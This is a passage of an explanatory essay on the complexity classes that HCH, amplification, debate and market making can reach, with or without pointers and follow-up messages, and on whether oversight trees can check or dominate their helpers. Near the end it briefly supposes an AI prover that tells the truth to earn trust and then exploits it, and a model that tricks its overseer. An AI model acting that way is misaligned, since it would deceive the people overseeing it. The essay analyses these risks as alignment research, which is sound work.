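A tree of constant depth can't solve any problem that the person couldn't solve alone. She and each of her copies have time to ask only polynomially many subquestions, so the whole tree contains only polynomially many nodes. Yang and colleagues get PSPACE from constant depth, but only because a context in their model can keep making calls for an exponentially long time without filling up.

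The depth also affects what amplification and distillation could achieve, since each round adds a layer to the tree. After 100 rounds without loss, the halving strategy could follow a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps on a short tape. The cell-by-cell strategy would need about 10³⁰ rounds for a run of the same length. Adding several layers per round would reduce both numbers of rounds in proportion, but the cell-by-cell strategy would still need too many to be feasible. PSPACE is therefore a better guide than EXP to what the loop could approach.

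### Could anyone build an optimal model?

A commenter under Hubinger's post argued that his results may undermine the case for safety. The argument has three premises:

- Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
- At their optimum, HCH and similar schemes solve problems outside P.
- The existing arguments that these schemes are safe are arguments about the optimum.

Therefore, nobody can build the optimal model, and the existing arguments don't show that the models people can build would be safe.

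The commenter noted that this depends on PSPACE being larger than P, which nobody has proved. Hubinger's stronger result strengthens the objection because it replaces PSPACE with EXP, which is proven to be larger than P.

The first premise isn't literally true. As another reader pointed out, ordinary computers do run programs for problems outside P. These programs finish on small inputs but take far too long on large ones. The same is true of the tree. A computer can easily store the two million answers for a run of 1,000 steps, but it could never store 2²⁰¹ of them. The objection holds for an optimal model as Hubinger defines it, which has to answer every question correctly. It is weaker against a model that only has to handle questions of moderate size.

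Another reply was that P was only meant to stand for whatever a person can do. The first premise then becomes "nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't solve", which is much less plausible. The objector answered that Hubinger's post literally assumes that people can solve every problem in P. The defender thought this was a poor description of people. A person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P, but she can decide whether a logical formula with fewer than ten clauses has a solution, which in general is probably outside P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, while people have a fixed amount of time and attention.

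Hubinger said he had assumed what he needed for the proofs to work, and thought it reasonable to treat them as analogies that show how powerful the schemes are in theory. The defender agreed, but found these proofs less convincing than the original one for debate. In that proof, two debaters narrow down a disagreement, as people hope they would in real debates. In Hubinger's proofs, people simulate a Turing machine step by step, and nobody expects a tree to solve real problems that way. A person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery has no program to simulate. The EXP result shows that the weak rules allow very long computations, but not that people could find a useful way to divide up a question like hers.

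The defender also thought the gap between the optimum and real models was easy to accept. Reinforcement learning researchers are more willing to trust an algorithm if they can prove that it would reach the best policy with unlimited data and computing power, even though no real system has either. This is a good reason to prefer a scheme with such a proof to one without, but it doesn't answer the objector's point about safety, because a model that falls short of the optimum may fail in ways the proof doesn't cover.

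Hubinger accepted most of this. He agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the schemes. He thought it meant researchers also needed guarantees that hold away from the optimum. The cell-by-cell strategy shows how demanding those guarantees would have to be. In a run of 1,000 steps, about a million questions can affect the final answer. A model that gets one in a million of them wrong would make about one mistake per run, and a single wrong symbol can change everything the machine does afterwards.

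## What do pointers add to what the tree can solve?

Weak HCH with a message cap can't solve problems outside EXP, because its nodes can write only a limited number of different questions. A pointer lets a node pass on any amount of text in a few characters. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger proves that pointers to text let the tree solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems for which some computer program stops with the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it uses.

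R is larger than EXP. For example, deciding whether a statement about adding whole numbers is true is in R but outside EXP, because it takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. The halting problem, deciding whether a given program will ever stop, is outside R because no program solves it for every input.

### Splitting the tape into two lists

In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each node carries out one step of a Turing machine and copies the whole tape into a question for the next node. The proof for strong HCH keeps this chain and changes only how a node writes down the tape. The node splits the tape at the head into two lists, one for the cells to the left and one for the cells to the right, each starting with the cell nearest the head. Each entry in a list is a symbol and a pointer to the rest of the list.

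Suppose the machine is in state A with its head on a 0, and its table tells it to write a 1, move right and stay in state A. In Ought's notation, the node's question is "State A, reading 0, left #1, right #2". She does the following:

- She opens #2, because the head is about to move right, and sees "0, then #3". The head will therefore be on another 0.
- She adds the newly written 1 to the front of the left list by writing "[1, then #1]". The brackets turn this into a new pointer.
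- She asks a fresh copy about "State A, reading 0, left [1, then #1], right #3".
- She returns whatever the copy answers.

If the system restarts pointer numbering in each message, the copy sees the same words as the first node, but each pointer now leads to a different list than before. When the machine moves left, the node opens the left list instead. If a list is empty, the node treats the next cell as blank.

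Each node opens one pointer, creates another and asks one question, so its work no longer depends on the length of the tape. Hubinger's nodes also copy the original problem into every question, which makes their work proportional to the length of the problem but still independent of the length of the tape. The same induction as before shows that the answer is correct.

Two details of the printed proof need adjusting. Like Hubinger's rules for EXP, it starts with an empty tape, so the root first has to build a list containing the problem, one symbol at a time. It also describes the lists as doubly linked, with each entry pointing to both of its neighbours. One-way links are enough, since the tape is already split at the head. With two-way links, a node that changed one entry would also have to replace the neighbours that point to it, then their neighbours, and so on along the whole tape, because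 nobody in the tree can alter existing data.

### Programs that never stop

Hubinger claims R only for machines that are known to halt. If a machine runs forever, so does the chain, and each node waits for an answer that never comes. An optimal model, as he defines it, only has to agree with what the person would say with the model's help. In an endless chain, the model meets this condition whether every node answers "accept" or every node answers "reject".

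A different strategy removes this ambiguity and leads to a result that Hubinger doesn't discuss. Suppose the person at each node returns the number of steps left before the machine stops. If the machine stops at her position, she returns zero. Otherwise, she returns one more than the next node's count, or "never" if the next node didn't give a count. The count is represented by a pointer to a list with one entry for each step, so nobody has to write it out.

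If the machine never stops, each node's count would have to be one shorter than the previous node's. A finite list can't keep getting shorter forever, so the only consistent answer is "never". An optimal model would therefore solve the halting problem, as long as every pointer leads to a finite amount of text. Taken literally, Hubinger's definition puts strong HCH beyond R, but only by assuming a model that no computer could run.

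A strong tree that always finishes solves exactly the problems in R, the class of decidable problems. It can't solve anything outside R, because a computer could carry out every node's work and open every pointer.

### One strategy for every program

Hubinger's person needs a different strategy for each problem, because each problem has its own machine with its own table. Ought reaches the same conclusion with a single strategy, in which the nodes simulate a universal Turing machine. This machine can imitate any other by reading that machine's table from its own tape. The people in the tree therefore need only one set of instructions. They receive the program as data behind a pointer, but someone outside the tree still has to supply it.

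Ought also suggests that the nodes could act as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its model is the recursive interpreter for the Scheme language in the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*. If the expression is (3 + 4) × (2 + 5), a node sees only "the product of #1 and #2". She asks one copy to evaluate #1, another to evaluate #2, and a third to multiply the results. To apply a function, she gives a copy the function's body and a list of what each variable stands for. The body, the list and the values can all be behind pointers, so she can do this for a program of any size.

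Ought thinks this would probably be straightforward for an interpreter without definitions or assignments, which would require nodes to change data. Functions in such a language can't refer to themselves by name, but a function can receive itself as an argument, which lets it repeat a calculation as often as necessary.

The interpreter's tree branches wherever the program has separate parts, so it resembles a person dividing up a question more than a chain of single steps does. But the people in the tree are still carrying out instructions someone else wrote.

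### Where the gap between EXP and R comes from

The difference between EXP and R depends entirely on the message cap. Without a cap, nodes in a weak tree can pass on a tape that grows by a cell at each step. If each node may spend time proportional to the length of its question, it can always copy the tape it receives, so weak HCH reaches R by the original whole-tape strategy.

Hubinger's definitions allow both readings. Questions can be any finite strings, and the person takes time polynomial in the length of what she reads. But in the proof he compares the tape with the length of the original problem, which amounts to a cap for the whole tree. If he had compared it with the length of each node's own question, the same proof would have given R. The cap is the better model of people, because after a million steps an uncapped node might have to read a million symbols, the length of a long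 novel, to carry out one line of a table.

Pointers help only if their full addresses don't count towards the cap. Suppose every pointer has one permanent address, which nodes have to write out in full. Then the number of possible questions, including those with pointers, is no larger than in weak HCH with the same cap, and each question always means the same thing. The upper bound for weak HCH therefore still applies, so the tree can't solve problems outside EXP. To reach R, the system has to keep the addresses itself and show each node only a short local label such as #1.

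| What nodes can send | With a message cap | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | EXP | R |
| Pointers with full addresses that count towards the cap | EXP | R |
| Pointers with short local labels | R | R |

This also explains how strong HCH exceeds the upper bound that Yang and colleagues prove for systems of language models and tools. In their model, a tool always gives the same reply to the same string. A system that opens pointers doesn't meet this condition, because the content of #1 depends on which node opens it.

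The length of an address hardly matters for any tree anyone could build. A 64-bit address can distinguish about 18 quintillion items and takes up the same space as eight characters of plain English text.

### Do follow-up messages add anything?

Hubinger's nodes never send follow-up messages, so his result doesn't depend on them. His model treats a person as a fixed procedure, so a node can easily imitate a follow-up under the weak rules. Instead of asking a snapshot "What about a soccer field?", the node can paste the earlier exchange about the football field into a question to a fresh copy. If the copy gets the same messages and asks the same subquestions, she ends up in the same state as the snapshot. Real people are less predictable, so a fresh reader of page 812 in the court record might settle on the other Harris.

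The imitation works only as long as the transcript fits in a message. If the cap is 1,000 words and each question and each answer takes 200, two exchanges and a new question fill the message exactly, and after a third exchange the transcript no longer fits. The snapshot then holds more than any message could, so it serves as storage.

This lets nodes do without pointers to data. Suppose a node tells a new copy, "Remember that this symbol is 1 and that @7 has the rest of the tape." The node gets back @8, a pointer to the copy who has heard this message. Anyone who asks @8 what she remembers learns the symbol and receives the pointer @7. Asking doesn't change the snapshot, so @8 works like an entry in one of Hubinger's lists.

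Ought's version of strong HCH, with follow-up messages and pointers to nodes, therefore reaches R as well. So does Zhu's version with shared memory, because the nodes can use the memory as the tape. Follow-up messages don't enlarge the class of solvable problems if every transcript fits under the cap. The extra power comes from being able to pass on a short label for something too long to send, such as a snapshot.

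### What a thousand steps cost

For a run of 1,000 steps that starts on a short tape, the three strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Nodes | Contents of each question | Storage outside the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the whole tape | About 1,000 | Up to about 1,000 symbols | None |
| Ask about one cell at a time | About 10⁴⁷⁷, or up to two million if nodes reuse answers | A time and a cell number | None, or a table of answers |
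| Pass on pointers | About 1,000 | A state, a symbol and two pointers | About 1,000 list entries |

At this size, passing on the whole tape is practical. A thousand symbols take up less than a page, and if the tape grows by one cell per step, the nodes copy about half a million symbols in total. This total grows with the square of the number of steps. In a run of a million steps, the nodes would copy about half a trillion symbols, and the last nodes would each have to read about a million. With pointers, each of the million nodes would have the same small task as before. If each task took a minute, one worker could do them all in just under two years without breaks.

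Only the cell-by-cell strategy can handle a tape longer than the cap without storage outside the messages, but it asks the same questions repeatedly. Pointers let the tree store the tape once, and each step adds at most one entry to it.

Pointers also reduce the depth of the tree, which matters for amplification and distillation because each round adds a layer. In a weak tree, repeatedly halving a run works only if the tape fits in a message. With pointers, it always works, because a reply consists of a state, a symbol and two pointers to lists of any length.

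| Depth of a tree with a message cap | Weak HCH | With pointers that have short local labels |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | P | P |
| Polynomial | PSPACE | EXP |
| No limit | EXP | R |

The middle entry in the last column follows from halving. Repeatedly halving a run of exponential length takes only polynomially many levels, so the tree can solve everything in EXP. It can't solve more, because a tree of polynomial depth has at most exponentially many nodes, each doing a polynomial amount of work, and a computer could do all of that work in exponential time.

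For a run of 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) on a tape that grows too long for a message, the strong tree needs 30 levels, while the cell-by-cell strategy needs about a billion. The strong tree still needs about two billion nodes. A distilled model that answered directly would avoid running those nodes, but it would have to produce the entire tape that the pointers in its reply refer to. That tape could be a billion cells long, which would fit on an ordinary disk. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the tree would need only 100 levels, but no disk could hold the tape.

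### Does the result hold when people are black boxes?

In all these proofs, a precisely specified machine solves a precisely specified problem. In June 2025, Irving argued that proofs about AI safety should also relativise, meaning that they should still hold when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever it is. Complexity theorists call this box an oracle. It might be a random function, a powerful problem solver or a person's preferences. Irving wants proofs to relativise because people look like black boxes to everyone else. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write her down as a circuit and do algebra on it.

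Interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions a powerful prover she doesn't trust, show what can go wrong. A single prover can convince her of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The method turns a logical formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The resulting polynomial is also defined at other numbers, such as 7 or 5,000, and the verifier tests the prover's claims at numbers she picks at random. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. If the degree is ten and she chooses from a million numbers, a false claim about one of these polynomials passes her test with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

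Now suppose part of the formula depends on whether a lawyer would accept a contract with clause x in it. The lawyer can answer if the clause is in (1) or out (0), but there is no contract in which x is 7. The verifier can no longer carry out her test, and with a random black box, a single prover can't reach everything in PSPACE. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the method still works if all parties can also consult a low-degree extension of the black box, a polynomial that agrees with it on ordinary inputs and also has values for numbers like 7, but nobody has such an extension for a person.

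A second prover who argues the opposite side solves the problem. In a typical PSPACE problem, the task is to decide whether there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂, and so on, that makes a formula true. One debater chooses the x's and the other the y's. The judge only has to evaluate the formula once, for ordinary values, so she can consult the lawyer as usual. Debate can therefore solve PSPACE problems whatever the black box contains. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, ICML 2026) shows that a single prover can also work with a black box, provided that the box is a low-degree polynomial or that the result of the computation would stay the same if a small fraction of the box's answers were wrong.

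HCH has no provers to distrust, and its proofs relativise almost automatically. When the machine consults the black box, the node responsible for that step consults it too. The only difficulty is that a machine with a long tape can ask the box a question longer than the message cap, which a weak node can't pass on. The EXP result therefore holds with a black box only if the questions are short. A strong node can pass on a pointer to the question instead, as long as the box can open it. If the box is a person with 15 minutes, she will read only a small part of a long question anyway.

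Irving regards relativisation as necessary but not sufficient. A black box that everyone can consult represents human judgment and its limits, but it doesn't represent gaps in what the machines can compute. He also accepts that someone may find an application that breaks the rule, such as one where a stronger verifier replaces a person.

### Two competing provers with pointers

Irving compared what provers need in order to reach three complexity classes, with and without the requirement that the result relativise.

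| Class | Without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate with each other | Two competing provers who can each question the other |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers into data of any size |

NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For debate to solve these problems, one debater asks the other a series of questions, and she has to answer each without seeing her earlier answers. This commits her to a single solution, since answers made up separately would soon contradict each other. The judge needs to see only a small part of that solution.

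RE is the class of problems, including the halting problem, for which a program can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Irving credits Christiano with the idea of using pointers here. The debaters can commit to a two-dimensional table of any size, share pointers into it with each other and the judge, and move a pointer from one entry to the next in a way the judge can verify.

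Such a table can record the whole run of a machine, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of the tape. A debater who claims that the machine stops commits to a complete table. Each entry depends only on three entries in the row above, as in the cell-by-cell strategy, so her opponent can refute a false table by pointing to one entry that doesn't follow. The judge checks either four entries, the starting row, or the final state. The judge never has to wait for a machine that may not stop, because the debater has to supply the finished run. A tree that works forward one step at a time can't avoid that wait, which is why a strong tree that has to finish only reaches R.

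Irving said the judge's work never exceeds a fixed polynomial in the length of the original question. He was replying to a reader who worried that a dishonest prover could keep the judge busy forever with longer and longer pointers. He said the provers may have to do unlimited work in the background, but a dishonest prover can't force an honest one to do much more work than an honest debate would take.

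### Irving's doubts about the result

Irving calls the use of pointers to reach RE "very silly", because no computer will have an internal state of unlimited size. The same objection applies to Hubinger's proof for R. On a real computer, pointers raise the limit on the tape from the length of a message to the size of a disk. Two pages of text hold about 5,000 characters, while a one-terabyte disk holds about a trillion, or 200 million times as many. This is a large practical gain, but every problem the system solves still has to fit on the disk.

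His other objection is to the pointers themselves. If the table can be any size, a position in it can take any number of bits to write down, so nobody can show it to the judge directly. She has to use the pointer without reading it and trust that it leads to the right place. The local labels in strong HCH require the same trust. A node can check that #3 opens to "0, then #4", but not that this is the same list an earlier node put there. The proof assumes that nobody can tamper with a pointer and that the system never opens the wrong one.

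Hubinger gives a similar proof that market making with pointers also reaches R. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. In the proof, the person accepts only arguments of a fixed form, such as "one step takes the machine from this position to that one, and the model predicts 'accept' from there". She can check the step herself, and by induction the prediction is correct at every position from which the machine eventually stops.

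Irving doubted this result in an earlier answer to a forum question, *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*. He thought "market making = R" was unlikely to be the right theorem once someone took the practical obstacles into account, though he had no formal model for this intuition. One obstacle is that training can draw on only a limited number of answers from real people. The existing formalisation ignores this limit, and the proof needs the model to be right about every position the machine passes through. He still found the scheme interesting and suggested reformulating it with the limit built in, which he expected to give a smaller but more useful class.

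## Does being able to ask the same helper again make the decomposition unnecessary?

A commenter under one of Christiano's posts on amplification and distillation argued that follow-up messages could make the person in the training loop redundant. After enough rounds, the model she consults is better at answering questions than she is. In weak HCH, she still has to find good subquestions for it. In strong HCH, she can give it the original question and tell the same copy to keep going for as long as it makes progress. She no longer has to break the question down, so a program that repeatedly sent the word "continue" could replace her.

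The commenter also argued that this would remove factored cognition from the scheme. The person splits questions only in the amplification step, and the lower levels of the tree exist only in the sense that the model imitates a person who consulted an earlier model. If the person stops splitting questions, the scheme becomes a model overseeing its successor, with more time to think than the successor gets. The commenter thought this might work too. But anyone who wanted to keep decomposition would have to tell the person not to use follow-ups in this way, so the commenter saw strong HCH as trading security for capability, while others saw it as a plain improvement.

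### Dividing the work or prolonging it

Rafael Harth explains in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020) why the loop normally needs decomposition. The model improves every round while the person stays the same. To train a successor that can answer harder questions, she has to take a question the current model can't answer and find subquestions that it can. If no such subquestions exist, or she isn't clever enough to find them, the models may stop improving at that level. Follow-ups offer a way around this, because the current model only needs to be able to reach the answer with more time.

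Harth adds in a footnote that amplification could work without decomposition, but that it would then no longer imitate HCH, and its defenders would need an entirely different argument that the training target is safe. This holds for the HCH he describes, in which people split questions, but strong HCH also allows a person to send only follow-ups.

Suppose the initial model does as well as a person with 15 minutes, and in each round the person sends ten messages to one copy of the current model. If distillation loses nothing, the next model can do in one reply what used to take ten sessions. After three rounds, a single reply is worth 1,000 sessions, or 250 hours of one person's thinking. The loop still approaches a version of strong HCH, but one in which a single long-lived copy does the work. That is close to the original aim of finding out what the person would say if they could think for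 as long as they liked. Safety arguments that rely on small, separate pieces of thinking no longer apply.

Decomposition would disappear, as the commenter claims, only if she never splits a question in any round. If she splits questions for five rounds and then switches to follow-ups, each reply approximates the work of a five-level tree, and she is asking that tree to continue its work.

Christiano's plan also already included running a single model for longer. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu describes amplification as running an aligned agent for much longer, or running many copies and having them work together. He says people often mistakenly think the agenda consists *entirely* of running an assistant for longer, training a new one to imitate the result, and repeating. In his view, this captures a key idea behind how the assistants become more capable, but leaves out the parts that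 are supposed to keep them aligned, such as inspecting their thinking.

One of those parts is an audit. The newly trained model is stronger than the model it replaces but much weaker than the amplified system that trains it. Occasionally, the amplified system makes the new model justify an answer in full and penalises it heavily for anything subversive. An overseer who has thought for longer could also do this. The amplified system's advantage comes from extra computation, and splitting the question is only one way to use it.

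### What security the person gives up

The commenter didn't say how follow-ups would reduce security, but the FAQ suggests two ways. Zhu proposes limiting how long the first assistant can reflect on each question, so that it is too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer couldn't recognise. Asking the same copy a thousand follow-ups removes that limit, while a thousand fresh copies each stay within it, although the system they form together may not.

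Follow-ups also make it harder to use reliability amplification, Christiano's term for combining agents that are right some of the time into a system that is right nearly always. If each copy has an 80% chance of being right and the copies make their mistakes independently, a majority of 11 will be right about 99% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. But 11 continuations of one snapshot all start with any mistakes already in it, and voting can't correct those.

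How much security she loses therefore depends mostly on how long a copy may work before someone else has to take over from what it has written. Designers can set this limit in both weak and strong HCH. A copy that gets a year in a weak tree can think without interruption for longer than a copy in a strong tree that gets 15 minutes in total for all the messages it receives. Follow-ups wouldn't give the copy in the strong tree any extra time.

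### Weak HCH can prolong the work too

Ought's taxonomy includes a method called iteration, in which a series of workers tackle the same problem. Each receives the problem, the number of calls remaining, and the previous worker's partial answer. With x as the problem and H as a worker, three calls look like this:

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first. She starts from nothing and knows that two more workers will follow. The next worker improves on her answer, and the last one, with no calls remaining, gives the final version. They can leave notes for each other if each has time to read what she receives and write what she passes on.

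A weak tree can do the same if the root gives the question and the notes so far to one fresh copy after another, asking each to carry on. Nobody splits the question into parts. The nodes that pass on the whole tape in Hubinger's first proof also work this way. Banning follow-ups would therefore not force anyone to decompose a question.

The message cap limits how far a weak tree can go this way. If messages are capped at 1,000 words, the notes after 1,000 sessions contain at most one word per session on average. Pointers to data remove this limit, even without follow-ups, because each worker can add a page to a notebook and pass on a pointer to it. But the next worker still has only 15 minutes to find what she needs there.

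### What the next worker doesn't get

The important difference between notes and a snapshot is what happens to thoughts that nobody wrote down.

| How the work continues | What carries over | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy reads notes | Whatever earlier copies chose to write | The message cap |
| A fresh copy can open the full transcript through a pointer | Every message and reply, but no unspoken thoughts | The time she has to read it |
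| A true snapshot continues | Everything, including skills and hunches | Her own memory |

With human workers, only the first two are possible, since nobody can save a person's state of mind.

A language model with fixed weights computes each reply from the text in its context. If the system saves all of that text, including any working the model wrote for itself, a fresh copy can resume from the same position. Asking such a model a follow-up question is therefore iteration with very complete notes. If the system saves only the replies, without the working, the next copy has to reconstruct the reasoning, as a human worker would.

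The commenter's objection is strongest against a model that carries a numerical memory from one session to the next. Chains of workers with notes are still factored cognition in a minimal sense, because each piece of thinking begins and ends with written text. Such a model doesn't meet even that standard, because its thinking no longer starts from text that another copy or a person could read.

### What the model has to learn

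In weak HCH, a training example is a question and the answer that the person gave with the model's help. In strong HCH, her answer also depends on what she has already heard, so the model has to take a saved state and a message as input and produce a reply and a new state.

If the state is a transcript, the new state is the old transcript plus the latest exchange, so the model only has to learn the reply. Ought's meta-execution, which uses a whole tree to decide what a single agent should do next, can be more selective about memory. The tree receives a description of the agent's situation, including its state, and returns an action and an updated state, so it has to decide explicitly what the agent should remember.

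If the state is a person's mind, the trainers can't record it. They can give the model only the transcript, and the model has to guess the rest. For example, the worker who read page 812 of the court record didn't write down which Harris the porter meant. Suppose 70% of workers with that transcript would have the elder in mind and 30% the younger. A model that imitates them perfectly will say "the elder" 70% of the time. Two nodes that send it the same follow-up may therefore get different answers, whereas a true snapshot would have the same Harris in mind both times. A model trained on transcripts can be consistent here only if someone writes the name down.

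Long conversations are also hard to train for. Like Christiano's predictor that trained on random strings, a model trained on conversations of up to ten exchanges has no examples of later ones, such as the thousandth. To get them, the trainers have to run conversations that long and have a person, with the model's help, write replies near the end. Fresh copies with capped notes avoid most of this difficulty because the thousandth session's input is no longer than the tenth's, though the notes may become stranger over time.

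### Skills that take years to learn

True snapshots would be most useful for things that people can learn but can't easily write down. Someone who knows no calculus could study it for 1,000 hours in 4,000 sessions of 15 minutes, and every node in the tree could then consult a snapshot of her. Without snapshots, a fresh copy of her could follow a pointer to a textbook and look up the rule for differentiating a product, but she wouldn't have a practised student's sense of which method is likely to work.

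Alex Zhu raised an extreme case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. He often couldn't say how he found them, and credited a family goddess. Zhu could see how people might verify such results by spelling out each step in words, but not how they could reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

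One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find n and a house x such that the house numbers to the left of x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved every case of the puzzle. He said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

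A weak tree can easily find the answer for this street. The condition is equivalent to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so the root can ask a different copy to check each of the 451 possible values of n to see whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Only n = 288 works, with x = 204.

The general solution takes more insight. The condition is equivalent to (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, so (2n + 1)/(2x) is very close to the square root of 2. Cutting off the continued fraction for that root, 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), after more and more terms gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the puzzle. For example, 17/12 gives a street of 8 houses with x = 6, and 577/408 gives the 288 houses.

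Any node can check these steps, and a tree could find them by trying every standard way of rewriting an equation and comparing the results with a list of known types. Ramanujan recognised the type immediately. A tree with enough copies can search instead when someone has already written the list, but many of Ramanujan's results weren't of a known type.

In the discussion under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, one reader argued that Ramanujan's thinking wasn't wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so anything that can imitate modern Fields medallists should be able to imitate him. This makes Ramanujan less of a special case, but Zhu had the same doubt about every mathematician since him, and the argument doesn't answer it because an ordinary person's tree would still have to reproduce what a medallist does.

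### Does the tree have to know everything its helper knows?

Zhu's question was about a property that Christiano calls ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. To find out what the system believes, we ask it. A computation such as a chess program may not answer questions, so Christiano lets us attribute beliefs to it by any reasonable method. For example, we might assume the program is trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules.

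Whether the tree is "better informed" than an automated theorem prover depends on who is judging. The tree *epistemically dominates* the prover for an observer if she would adopt the tree's estimates on every question, even after learning the prover's estimates and other facts about both sets of beliefs. For example, if the tree dominates the prover and gives a conjecture a 70% chance of being true, she would also give it 70%, even after learning that the prover gives it 20%.

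Christiano thinks that whether his training loop produces aligned models depends largely on whether HCH is universal. If the overseer knows everything the model it is training knows, we have no reason to expect the model to trick it successfully. But if a model has Ramanujan's intuitions and the overseer doesn't, the model may know things the overseer can't take into account.

A reader guessed that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way. This seemed plausible to the reader, who doubted, however, that it would take little work. Christiano had assumed that a tree with a budget of kN, for some small fixed k, would dominate anything that a tree with a budget of N could simulate. But a convoluted program can be much harder to understand than to run. To explain a prover like Ramanujan, the tree might first need a new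 theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. The budget it needs might grow faster than any fixed power of N.

Another reader suggested weakening the requirement for trees that filter out dangerous computations by letting them reject any computation they can't understand within kN steps. This would limit the work required, but the tree could not use the Ramanujan-like prover.

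The reader who had proposed reverse-engineering also argued that if the overseer understands everything the model does and adjusts it a little at a time during training, the overseer is in effect programming it by hand. Ordinary programming would probably be more efficient. In a follow-up post, the reader worried that such a scheme could hardly compete with machine learning that no one has to understand.

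The reply to that post was that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. The tree can therefore benefit from Ramanujan's intuitions without having them. If the prover's claims have been true whenever anyone could check them, the tree can conclude that the prover outputs true statements. This is a simpler hypothesis than "the prover outputs true statements only when someone can check", so the tree can reasonably extend its trust to claims that nobody can check. A node can ask how often the prover has been right as an ordinary subquestion.

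A track record isn't enough if the prover has aims of its own. It might output true statements to earn trust and exploit that trust later, and nothing in its output so far would reveal this. To dominate such a prover, the tree has to know what is happening inside it, which again requires all the work of reverse-engineering. The reply left open whether universality is achievable in such cases.

### Who understands the answer?

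In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a large group of agents doesn't inherit its members' alignment when the group understands something they don't. His example was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for producing replies in it. Yudkowsky holds that the room as a whole can understand Chinese. But when the room orders from a restaurant, the person inside can't express her own taste because she doesn't know it is ordering food.

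Christiano answered that his case for alignment didn't rest on the claim that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* treats the problem as unsolved and asks whether people can decompose every task they care about without building an AI "out of human transistors". A tree that keeps its knowledge of calculus in notes, with workers who look up one rule at a time, nearly fits that description.

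A true snapshot does better here because the person who studied for 1,000 hours understands calculus herself and can object if someone wants to use it for a purpose she dislikes. But designers can't assume that she keeps her values over a very long period of study, any more than they could with someone who lived for 10,000 years.

Snapshots would also help the tree's answers reflect what its helpers know. Someone who had studied the theorem prover for years might develop a feel for when it is right, and could say that a new claim has an 80% chance of being true without being able to explain why. Because we learn the tree's beliefs by asking it, her estimate would count as one of them even though nobody could write down the skill behind it. Christiano noticed that restricting people to very small inputs has the opposite effect, since a person may have know-how that she can use only when she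 sees a lot at once.

But the rest of the tree couldn't check her reasoning and would have to rely on her track record, as it does with the prover. Replacing that machine with a person would be an improvement only to the extent that the other nodes have better reason to trust her motives.

The gain also depends on true snapshots, which neither human workers nor models trained on transcripts can provide. For them, a follow-up only makes the notes longer. A trained model can still acquire skills that nobody writes down, because distillation over thousands of examples can build them into its weights. The model then has the fluency that a snapshot would have preserved, but its overseer lacks this fluency.

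## How much harder is a strong tree to check?

A checker can ask whether the person at a node acted sensibly on what she saw, or whether her answer is right. She can act sensibly and still be wrong, because she relies on what other nodes tell her. Pointers to data often make it easier to check her conduct but can make it much harder to check her answer.

### Whether a node acted sensibly

In a tree with pointers to data, the person at a node sees her question, the answers that come back, and the contents of any pointer she opens. A checker needs to see only the same things to judge what she did. The contents of a pointer she never opened can't have influenced her, so the checker can leave it closed too. If she should have opened it, the checker can usually tell from her question.

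In the court record example, one node replied with two lists joined into one, without reading either. That reply is sensible whatever the lists contain. Ought points out that the system can store such a reply and reuse it for any other content behind the pointers. Checkers save work in the same way, because they need to judge each view only once.

Suppose the nodes simulate a Turing machine with five states and two symbols, and keep its tape behind pointers. Each node sees a state, a symbol and the one list entry she opens, which is a 0, a 1 or the end of the list. That makes 30 combinations, so a checker can cover a run of a million steps with 30 judgments. In a weak tree that passes the whole tape along, nodes rarely see the same text twice, so a checker would have to read a tape for every step.

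Follow-up messages, by contrast, make checking harder. A snapshot's reply depends on everything she has heard, so a checker needs the whole transcript, which may be much longer than any single message. If the snapshot is of a real mind, her reply also depends on thoughts she never wrote down, such as which Harris she had in mind on page 812. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a proposal for a practical system, leaves out follow-ups for other reasons: pointers to data already provide most of the benefit, people with 15 minutes can't build up much private knowledge, and a dialogue is awkward to update when something earlier changes.

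The tree can fail even if every node passes this check. Ought worries about computations in which nobody does anything that looks like a mistake given what they can see, but nobody sees the big picture either. This happened when the two nodes filed one vehicle as "the van" and "the white lorry".

### Whether her answer is right

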